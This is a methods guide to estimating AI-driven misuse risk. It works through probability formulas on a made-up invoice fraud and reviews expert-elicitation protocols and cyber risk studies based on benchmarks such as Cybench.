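*D* has to be the average loss, which can be very different from the typical loss. If 99 frauds cost their victims $20,000 each and one costs $2 million, the average is $39,800, about double what nearly every victim loses. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such rare, enormous losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

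### Estimating each step given the earlier ones

The *conditional probability* of B given A, written P(B | A), is the chance of B in cases where A has happened. The chance that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For a longer pathway, the assessor multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. This is correct whether or not the steps influence each other, as long as each estimate is made assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

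In the invoice fraud, the chance of approval should be the share of believable requests that companies pay. Suppose a third of a fraudster's requests look genuine and companies pay a tenth of those. An auditor who is asked how often companies pay false invoices may answer "about 3 percent", because most of the requests she has seen fooled nobody. If the assessor multiplies her 3 percent by the one-third chance of looking genuine, he discounts for the unconvincing requests twice, and the result is a third of what it should be.

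Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume only that the attacker has succeeded at the previous step. That is enough if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. For example, a company that has paid a false invoice must have believed it, so an expert estimating the chance of moving the money only needs to know that the company paid. But Murray and colleagues also say that their steps need not follow the order of the attack. If they don't, success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the steps listed before it, and assuming only that the previous step succeeded can give the wrong answer.

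### Formulas for AND, OR and CHOICE

With AND, the chances multiply:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With OR, the actor fails only if every alternative fails:

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula assumes that failure at one alternative does not make failure at the others more likely. The CHOICE formula averages the alternatives' chances of success, weighting each by how often the actor picks it.

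### The invoice fraud in numbers

The table gives new invented probabilities for a fraudster who has time to approach each company both in writing and by phone.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research a target | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Written approach | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Voice approach | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| *At least one approach works (OR)* | *0.335* | *0.76* |
| Get the payment approved | 0.10 | 0.12 |
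| Move the money | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Whole fraud** | **1.07%** | **3.47%** |

Without AI, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.335, and the chance that the whole fraud succeeds is 0.8 × 0.335 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1.07 percent. With AI the same calculation gives 3.47 percent, which is 3.2 times as high.

If AI also lets him make 200 attempts a year instead of 50, his expected number of successes rises about 13-fold, from 0.54 to 6.9. At $20,000 per success, the expected annual loss grows from about $10,700 to $139,000. His chance of at least one success in the year rises from 42 percent to 99.9 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. A bank forecasting its losses needs the expected number of successes, while the police may care more about the chance that he succeeds at all.

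The result depends on how the two approaches combine. If he has time to try only one per company and always picks the better one, his chance of success rises by a factor of 2.9, from 0.96 to 2.74 percent.

A common mistake is to calculate the chance for each complete route and then join the routes with OR. That treats the company as deciding twice whether to pay and gives the fraudster two separate chances to move the money. The total chance of success becomes 1.12 percent without AI and 4.51 percent with it, so AI appears to make success 4 times as likely. Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating shared steps only once.

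They also mention a *leak* term, which accounts for unlisted routes, though they set it to zero to keep their models simple. Suppose the fraudster has a 5 percent chance of making a credible approach by a route that AI doesn't affect, such as post. Adding this as a third alternative lowers the overall increase from 3.2 times to 3.0 times. The fraud becomes more likely to succeed both with and without AI, but the proportional increase is larger without it.

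To account for safeguards, Murray and colleagues propose multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. This factor should apply only to the increase in success rate that AI provides, because attackers who are denied access can still try without it. If safeguards stop 80 percent of fraudsters from getting AI help, multiplying the full 3.47 percent success rate by 0.2 gives 0.69 percent, which is lower than the 1.07 percent rate without any AI. Including the blocked fraudsters' 1.07 percent success rate gives an average of 0.2 × 3.47 + 0.8 × 1.07, or about 1.55 percent.

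### Which step the gain comes from

The gain is hard to divide among the steps because their probabilities multiply, so each step's share depends on the order in which the steps improve. Improving the approaches adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success if they improve first, but 1.9 points if they improve last, because the other steps are already better.

Logarithms solve this because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The approaches become 2.27 times as likely to work and the whole fraud 3.23 times as likely to succeed, so the approaches account for ln 2.27 ÷ ln 3.23, or about 70 percent, of the gain, regardless of the order in which the steps improve. Murray and colleagues use *Shapley values*, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. They show that for a product these reduce to the same logarithms.

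| Step | AI multiplies its chance by | Share of the gain | If the step became certain, baseline success would multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research a target | 1.19 | 14.6% | 1.25 |
| Approach (either kind) | 2.27 | 69.8% | 2.99 |
| Get the payment approved | 1.20 | 15.5% | 10 |
| Move the money | 1.00 | 0% | 2.5 |

The last column follows because no chance can exceed 1. Perfecting a required step whose baseline chance is *p* multiplies the whole plan's chance of success by at most 1/*p*. When a step can be done by more than one approach, *p* is the combined chance of those approaches. The voice approach has a baseline chance of only 0.05, but a perfect phone call would not make the fraud 20 times as likely to succeed, because the written approach already works in some of the same cases. It could at most raise the combined chance from 0.335 to 1.

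Approval has by far the most room for improvement, and AI barely helps with it. A later model that made the research and the approach certain to succeed, but improved nothing else, would raise the fraud's chance of success only from the current model's 3.47 percent to 4.8 percent (0.12 × 0.4).

A step's share of the gain also differs from the reduction a developer would achieve by withdrawing help with that step. Without AI help for either approach, the chance of success falls from 3.47 to 1.53 percent, a cut of 56 percent. Withdrawing help only with writing cuts it by 24 percent, and withdrawing help only with phone calls cuts it by 18 percent, because the fraudster can still use the other approach.

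Logarithms can also show where attempts fail. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by SaferAI, the organisation behind the nine cyber models, describes a measure that compares the logarithms of each step's chance of success, giving less likely steps larger shares of the difficulty. In the fraud, approval accounts for 51 percent of the difficulty without AI and 63 percent with it, even though AI makes approval slightly easier.

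SaferAI modelled a ransomware attack on a small company and found that AI changed where the bottlenecks were. Without AI, attackers had more trouble gaining higher privileges on the network than moving through it, but with the best AI of late 2025, moving through it was harder. A company that had planned its defences around the old bottleneck might want to review them.

### When steps succeed or fail together

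Some companies are careless about everything. Suppose half of all companies are like this and the other half are careful, and a fraudster has to get past two checks at a single company. His chance of passing each check is 0.5 at a careless company and 0.1 at a careful one. The average for each check is 0.3, so an assessor who treated the checks as independent would put his chance of passing both at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The correct figure is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.13.

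The fraudster does better than the averages suggest because getting past the first check raises the chance that the company is careless from 50 to 83 percent. His chance of passing the second check is therefore 0.43, and multiplying 0.3 by 0.43 gives 0.13 again. An expert who answers the conditional question correctly accounts for this dependence automatically, but will miss it if they picture an average company at every step.

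The error grows with the number of steps. With five such checks, assuming they are independent gives a 0.24 percent chance of passing them all, but the true chance is 1.56 percent, more than six times as high.

With OR, assuming independence makes the estimate too high instead of too low. If passing either of two checks were enough, the calculation would give 0.51, while the true figure would be 0.47. A careful company is likely to see through both the email and the phone call, so a second method helps less than it would if the two were independent. Ignoring dependence can therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on how the steps combine.

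AI creates another form of dependence, because the same system helps with several steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They say most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. But modelling every relationship is a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. A poor estimate of how two quantities are related may also be worse than none. These are good reasons to keep the number of steps small.

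The factors in the risk equation can affect each other too. A commenter on SaferAI's article objected that the number of attacks would rise sharply if an attack became very profitable, and that victims losing a lot of money would improve their defences. SaferAI agreed that its models leave this out. In the invoice fraud, the higher success rate could attract new fraudsters, which would raise *N*. But companies might respond by phoning suppliers more often. If that cut the chance of approval with AI from 0.12 to 0.04, the fraud would succeed 1.16 percent of the time, close to the rate without AI.

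SaferAI considered linking the factors with *copulas*, mathematical functions that make quantities rise and fall together without changing their individual ranges. It decided against them because experts would have had to estimate the strength of every link.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram for calculating with probabilities that depend on one another. Each node is something uncertain, such as whether a company is careless, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. The arrows can't form a loop. Every node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for each state of the nodes that point to it.

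The example with two checks needs three nodes. "Type of company" has arrows to "first check" and "second check", and no arrow connects the checks directly. The network gives the correct probability of passing both, 0.13. An assessor can also enter a piece of evidence, and the network updates the other probabilities. For example, entering "the fraudster passed the first check" changes the probability that the company is careless to 83 percent.

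*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks because they can combine test results, incident records and expert opinion, and because an assessor can update them as new evidence arrives. However, a node with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities. The arrows between nodes also can't form a loop, so an ordinary network has no simple way to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

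In the networks that Murray and colleagues built for their nine cyberattacks, the starting nodes are an AI system's scores on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Each score is the hardest task the system can complete. Arrows run from the scores to the steps of the attack, the numbers of attackers and attempts, and the damage. A more capable AI can therefore improve several steps at once, which accounts for some of the dependence that Jackson and colleagues describe. If nobody knows how capable the attackers' AI is, the assessor can enter a range of scores with a probability for each.

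Every step in these networks either succeeds or fails. An intrusion that leaves traces counts as a full success, although the traces may make a later step harder. The networks also contain only enough information to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Unlike a complete Bayesian network, they can't be used to calculate other probabilities, such as the chance that one step succeeded given that another did.

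### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Experts rarely know a probability exactly, so Murray and colleagues collected a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. They then fitted a curve to each answer to show how likely the expert considered each value.

For probabilities they used the *beta distribution*. It can take many shapes, including lopsided ones, but never goes below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they used the *PERT distribution*, a version of the beta with adjustable limits. If *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest, the average is

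(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the fraudster will most likely make 200 attempts a year, but could make as few as 50 or as many as 800, the average is 275. Multiplying 200 by his 3.47 percent chance of success gives 6.9 expected successes, but using the average gives 9.5. Multiplying best guesses can therefore understate the expected harm when the quantities could be much higher than the best guesses but not much lower.

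To combine the curves, Murray and colleagues used *Monte Carlo sampling*, which means repeating a calculation with randomly drawn inputs:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
3. Combine the values to get one possible figure for annual harm.
4. Repeat many times and look at how the results are spread.

An assessor can use the spread to find an average, a range, or the chance that the average annual harm exceeds a given sum. The spread shows how unsure the experts are about the average, but it doesn't include random variation from year to year. Even if they all agreed that the average was exactly 6.9 successes a year, the fraudster might still have three one year and ten the next.

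Drawing all the values from one expert at a time matters because an expert who expects many attempts may also expect more of them to succeed. Suppose one expert predicts 100 attempts with a 2 percent chance of success, and another predicts 400 attempts with a 6 percent chance. The first expects 2 successes and the second expects 24, for an average of 13. Mixing their answers at random would lower the average to 10 and make the extreme results rarer, which would understate how much the experts disagree.

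### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best available in late 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The best AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated annual harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The hypothetical system raised the estimates further.

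The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and a language model simulating several experts produced the estimates for the rest, including these two. Its output included the argument that AI tools could slow down or mislead attackers. But some of the decrease came from its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Such ranges can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For instance, a baseline with a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100 has a PERT average of about 24. If the values with AI are 8, 12 and 20, the average is about 13. These two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

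Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor in the four-factor risk equation was consistently the main cause of the increase, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor. AI helped most with execution (running malicious code), impact (disrupting or damaging the target) and initial access (getting in). In the detailed results, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network were also among the steps it helped most. The pattern varied a great deal, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of initial access fell.

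The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI lets ransomware gangs take on bigger targets. In them, AI increased the number of attackers going after small companies but hardly changed the number going after large ones. For sabotage of infrastructure, the hypothetical system drew more attackers to large facilities, but successful attacks still increased less there than at small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to work on first. The comparisons have also become dated, because their late-2025 level assumed an AI that could solve 55 percent of Cybench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best score had reached about 93 percent by July 2026, so on that benchmark, at least, the hypothetical system is now close to an ordinary one.

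### Actors who notice mistakes and try again

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the actor gets one try at each. Kim and Potluri (2025) do this in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* to score dangerous instructions written by a language model, and then multiply the result by an estimate of the harm. They acknowledge that their method assumes an actor who can't check facts, ask the model follow-up questions, or request several answers and choose the best.

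Few people work like that. If a step has a chance *p* of succeeding on each try, and the actor notices a failure with probability *d* and can then try once more, his chance of completing the step is

p + (1 − p) × d × p

The table applies this to an imaginary plan of ten steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success per try, assuming that one try doesn't affect the next.

| What the actor can do | Chance of completing all ten steps |
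|---|---|
| Try each step once | 2.8% |
| Go through the whole plan a second time if it fails | 5.6% |
| Retry each step once, noticing half of his failures | 11% |
| Retry each step without limit, noticing half of his failures each time | 14% |
| Retry each step once, noticing every failure | 39% |

Noticing failures matters more here than having unlimited retries. An actor who learns only at the end that something went wrong gains little from a second attempt, because he has to get all ten steps right again.

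An AI system can therefore add a great deal without giving better first answers. Suppose the actor can retry each step once. If the system leaves the 0.7 unchanged but helps him notice every failure instead of half of them, his overall chance of success rises from 11 to 39 percent. A test that scored only the system's first answers would find no uplift.

Retries may help less than the table suggests, however, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer may give the same wrong answer again. If it is always right about seven of the ten steps and always wrong about the other three, asking again doesn't help the actor. Some steps also don't allow a second try. The invoice fraudster can rewrite an email before he sends it, but once a company has phoned the real supplier, it won't pay a corrected invoice. Even unlimited retries at research and the approach could not raise his chance of success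 above the 4.8 percent calculated earlier.

Errors in the estimates also compound. Kim and Potluri calculate that a deviation of about 10 percent in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1 percent. That applies when the deviations balance out around a known average. For example, steps of 0.63 and 0.77 multiply to 0.485, which is within about 1 percent of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But if the assessor underestimates all ten steps by 10 percent, the product is 35 percent of what it should be. Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates.

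When an AI agent can carry out the whole plan in a simulation, an assessor can measure how often it finishes instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports such results for a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the entire attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. A tenfold increase in the computing budget brought gains of up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Extra computing gives an agent more chances to notice mistakes and retry, although these figures don't show that this caused the gains. Measuring the whole attack includes the effects of any retries and any dependence between steps, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. With 2 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

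## Asking expert panels for estimates

Assessors ask specialists to estimate the numbers they can't get from experiments or existing data. Researchers can let an AI agent attack a simulated computer network and count how often it succeeds, but they can't run a similar test on the accounts departments of a thousand companies, and no dataset links an AI system's test scores to the share of false invoices that companies pay. Trials with human participants provide some of the missing numbers. But Murray and colleagues point out that such trials are costly, that nobody could stage a realistic one with a leading intelligence agency as the attacker, and that a trial measures only AI systems that already exist.

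Assessors ask several specialists because it is hard to know which one will estimate well. According to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, age, experience, publications and recommendations from colleagues are poor guides. Past accuracy on similar questions is the best guide, but assessors rarely have a record of it. Groups almost always do at least as well as their most highly regarded members.

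### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see one another's answers and then answer again. The steps are:

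1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the questions and answers them privately. Experts may consult any source except the other members of the panel.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the panel everyone's answers and asks why they differ.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again, privately, and is free to change nothing.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second set of answers mathematically.

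The discussion lets experts share evidence and check whether they all understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues label the answers with codenames, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) also recommends anonymous charts, so that a senior expert's figure carries no extra weight. This protection is only partial, because anyone who defends a figure in a small meeting has more or less revealed that it is theirs. Keeping the second answer private matters more, because an expert who went quiet in the meeting can still disagree in writing.

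In one exercise, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that discussion improved the estimates further. That study was about natural resource management, where researchers could compare the estimates with known answers. Researchers often can't do this with AI misuse, so even a well-run panel may be badly wrong without anybody finding out.

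### Four numbers for each question

For every quantity, the facilitator asks for:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the first two

Experts give the extremes before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they choose a range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could turn out very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages useless ranges such as 0 to 100 percent. Confidence starts at 50 percent because anything lower would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range.

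Experts choose the confidence level for their own ranges, because earlier research found that this made them less overconfident than giving everyone a fixed level, such as 80 percent. The analyst then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an auditor thinks companies will pay 40 of 1,000 believable false invoices, with a plausible range of 20 to 100 and 70 percent confidence. To convert this to an 80 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/70, which moves the low end from 20 to about 17 and the high end from 100 to about 109. This is crude, but the auditor sees the new range before the second round and can correct it.

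Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth number when the question is about the probability of a single event, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability. Murray and colleagues asked for all four numbers even for probabilities. Asking how many invoices out of 1,000 get paid avoids the problem, because the answer is a count.

The protocol also does not define "best guess". Murray and colleagues treat it as the single most likely value, which experts find easiest to give. If an expert reports an average instead, the resulting curve will have the wrong shape, and the difference can be large for quantities with lopsided distributions, such as the number of attempts.

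### A vague question and a repaired one

An assessor might begin by asking:

> How likely is it that AI would help a fraudster get a false invoice paid?

One expert could answer 95 percent, because a chatbot nearly always helps a little, and another 3 percent, because companies rarely pay. They might not disagree about anything. The question also leaves out who the fraudster is, which AI he has, what checks the company makes and what he would use otherwise. A better version is:

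> A former accounts clerk, working alone, sends one false invoice for about $20,000 to each of 1,000 companies with 50 to 250 employees. Every invoice reaches the person who handles payments and looks genuine to them at first sight. The companies make the checks that were usual in December 2026. The clerk has a paid chatbot subscription with its safeguards on, has used it weekly for six months, and can answer the companies' queries for 30 days. How many of the 1,000 companies pay within that time? What are your lowest plausible, highest plausible and most likely numbers, and how confident are you that the true number lies in your range? What would your answers be if the same clerk had only a search engine and the open-weight models he could use through public websites on December 1, 2026?

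The second sentence makes the question conditional on a believable invoice, and the last one sets the comparison condition.

Hemming and colleagues recommend having at least two specialists from outside the panel check the wording of the questions, and asking no more than 15 to 20 questions per day of face-to-face work. It also helps to start with a practice question, and Jiang and colleagues suggest tomorrow's temperature at noon because everyone soon learns the answer.

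Deciding how much background to provide is harder. Experts may stay too close to any figure they see, even an irrelevant one, so Hemming and colleagues would hold back existing data until after the first round. Jiang and colleagues send experts a file of evidence beforehand, and Murray and colleagues supply past cases and an estimate of the risk without AI. To estimate uplift, experts need some common starting point, or their disagreements about ordinary fraud will look like disagreements about AI. One compromise is to ask experts for their own no-AI estimates first, then show them the data.

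### Tying the questions to test results

A panel that estimates the effect of one chatbot has to meet again when the next one comes out. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues tie their questions to *key risk indicators*, which are measurable results that an assessor uses to infer a quantity in the risk model. They ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can solve, and then estimate how likely an attacker with full access to the system is to succeed at a given step.

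Murray and colleagues count a task as the "hardest" a system can solve if the system solves it more than nine times out of ten, also solves the easier ones, and usually fails at anything harder. Experts should consider what else such a system could probably do, not only the skill the task requires. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the assessor fills in the values between them.

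For the fraudster's phone calls, an assessor might use five levels of role-played conversation with someone from an accounts department. Suppose the panel estimates that a call would be believable 5 percent of the time if the AI could handle only level 1, and 8, 15, 30 or 40 percent of the time if it could handle up to level 2, 3, 4 or 5. The assessor can then use the 15 percent estimate for a new system that handles level 3 but not level 4, without reconvening the panel.

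Other evidence could serve as indicators, including red-teaming, uplift trials and incident reports. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work for many AI systems. They wanted tasks that were realistic, relevant to the attack, possible to rank by difficulty and still too hard for the best systems. They kept two of the 24 cybersecurity benchmarks they reviewed. Many of the others relied on multiple-choice questions or used another AI model to mark the answers.

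Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This is a reasonable guide, but some tasks take a long time because they are tedious rather than hard. BountyBench has no such measure, so a language model ranked its tasks by difficulty and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking.

### The pilot of March 2025

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group has got into a large company's systems through targeted emails and now has to develop and deploy malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent. For each of five Cybench tasks, the panel estimated how that chance would change if the group had an AI system that could solve the task.

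Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted. Two then couldn't attend and two left halfway, so seven finished. The researchers later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts worked in two separate groups during the two-hour workshop. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

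| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's final estimates | Group B's final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The second range describes an average across two groups that disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a system that could solve the hardest tasks. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than these self-contained puzzles, and that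 few criminals know how to use an AI system well.

Discussion within each group may have led to these positions. The groups' first answers for the easiest task overlapped. After one discussion, their initial estimates for the second task did not. Group A's ran from 35 to 55 percent and Group B's from 25 to 30 percent. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. This may have been a good argument, but Group A never had to answer it. With so few people, the split could also be chance, and the first answers may have overlapped because there was little to disagree about on the easiest task. An assessor who runs separate groups could have them swap written reasons before anyone gives a final answer.

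The wording also caused trouble. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how good the criminals were at using AI and how much time they had. Some weren't sure whether the AI could solve the task every time or had only done so once. Several felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Excluding the two people who had misunderstood was reasonable. It is safer, though, to check understanding before anyone answers, because afterwards it is easy to mistake an unwelcome estimate for a misreading.

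### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

For their December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues asked a panel for estimates on a whole scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Hemming and colleagues recommend aiming for 10 to 20 experts, though they cite evidence that panels improve only slightly beyond 6 to 12 members.

The 34 people who didn't take part are a bigger worry than the size of the panel. Jiang and colleagues warn that people who are eager to participate may hold stronger views than those who aren't, and recommend recording why others decline. They also advise against using people involved in the study, which is difficult in a small field. One of the pilot's authors was also on its list of participants. Variety matters too, because five auditors would probably share the same blind spots. A panel on the invoice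 fraud might include an auditor, a bank investigator, someone who pays invoices all day and a person who tests AI models.

Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round, which came to 400 numbers over two rounds. Between the rounds, *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, led the experts in an online discussion. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps that succeeded at least 85 percent of the time without AI.

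The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Quantities drew more disagreement partly because probabilities stop at 100 percent, whereas one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another twenty times as many. Even so, a panel's estimate of total harm may depend mostly on the numbers its members know least about.

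Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the rest. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how far the expert's best guess was from the group's average and how wide the expert's plausible range was. A correlation near 1 would mean that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the group, and one near 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but it isn't proof, because someone who has negotiated with ransomware gangs for years may have good reason to be both far from the group and sure of the answer.

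Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the estimate without AI, which the expert seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer for all five benchmark tasks, which could reflect fatigue or a considered view that AI makes no difference to the factor in question. A spreadsheet can flag such answers automatically. The assessor should then ask the experts about them before the second round closes, since only they can explain their answers.

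The experts' reasons were at least as informative as their estimates. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, citing the one-bitcoin deposit that the gang LockBit had asked of new partners. One of the sharpest disagreements was over getting the victim to pay. Some expected a system that was excellent at hacking to be a good negotiator too. Others replied that newer training methods can make a model much better at technical work without making it much better at writing, so a hacking benchmark is weak evidence of negotiating skill. A test of negotiation might settle that dispute where more hacking tests would not.

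### Panels simulated by an AI model

For the eight scenarios without a human panel, Murray and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One was a "red team operator", who breaks into companies' systems with their permission and cares about what works in practice. The model analysed each benchmark task, gave an estimate, and considered whether it was too confident. A second round made little difference, so the researchers used only one.

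On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human panel's on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the factors compounds such gaps, and in the full model the human panel's estimate of how much AI increased the risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

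The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans', and they sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Estimates should not fall as tasks get harder, because the instructions said the AI could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the harder task may have seemed less relevant to the step, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. They add that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates. The humans' consistency is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement.

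The low variety is a more serious problem, because five characters played by one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If *n* experts are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent experts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If simulated experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five of them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts, and a hundred to just under 1.25. Nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6. Adding simulated experts therefore makes the average look more reliable but barely improves it. Human experts also share errors, particularly if they read the same reports, but their different careers should make their errors less correlated.

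Simulated estimates can match a human panel's and still be wrong. Nobody knows the true values, and the comparison covers only one scenario. In an earlier test, the simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, which is weaker evidence of accuracy when the groups disagree.

Simulated panels are still useful for drafts. They can show which questions are ambiguous, produce arguments for human experts to challenge, and help an assessor decide which of several hundred estimates need human attention. Counting their answers as extra votes in a human panel would be a mistake, because one model's opinion would count five times. Where simulated panels are the only source, as in eight of the nine scenarios, the assessor should label the results as a single opinion.

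### When an indicator reaches its ceiling

A benchmark *saturates* when the best AI systems solve nearly all of it. In the phone-call example, a system that handles level 5 gets the panel's top estimate, 40 percent. The test has no harder level, so a later system that is far more persuasive also gets 40 percent, and the estimated risk stops rising.

Cybench has gone this way since the panel met. Murray and colleagues based their "state of the art" setting on the scores available in October 2025:

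| Benchmark | October 2025 setting | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% of the 37 tasks tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 100% of the 35 tasks tested (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) |
| BountyBench | 12.5%, with three tries per task (OpenAI's o3) | No newer score appears to be public |

The 2026 Cybench results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and count only first tries. Anthropic left out five of the benchmark's 40 tasks, but even if Mythos Preview had failed all five, it would have solved 87.5 percent of the full set. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the best models. BountyBench may have more room for scores to rise, but its public leaderboard was already out of date in 2025, so the old score is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

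The October 2025 setting was rough even at the time, because AI systems don't solve tasks neatly in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, o3 had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. On Cybench, the human panel had considered only five tasks, so the researchers had to round down to one that took the fastest team 11 minutes, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve many harder ones.

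Saturated tests can also hide differences between current models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. A panel that takes eight weeks can therefore take up much of the time in which its indicator is useful.

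An assessor can replace an indicator before scores reach its ceiling, and test a few AI systems on both the old and the new one to see how the scores correspond. Using several indicators at once is also possible but requires many more estimates. Two benchmarks with five levels each give 25 combinations, so a scenario with ten factors would need 250 sets of estimates per round instead of 50. Another option is to show the experts a full description of one AI system, with examples of its work. They would have better evidence, but their answers would apply only to that system. If the only available indicator has reached its ceiling, the assessor should report a top estimate of 40 percent as "at least 40 percent".

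### Combining the answers and reporting disagreement

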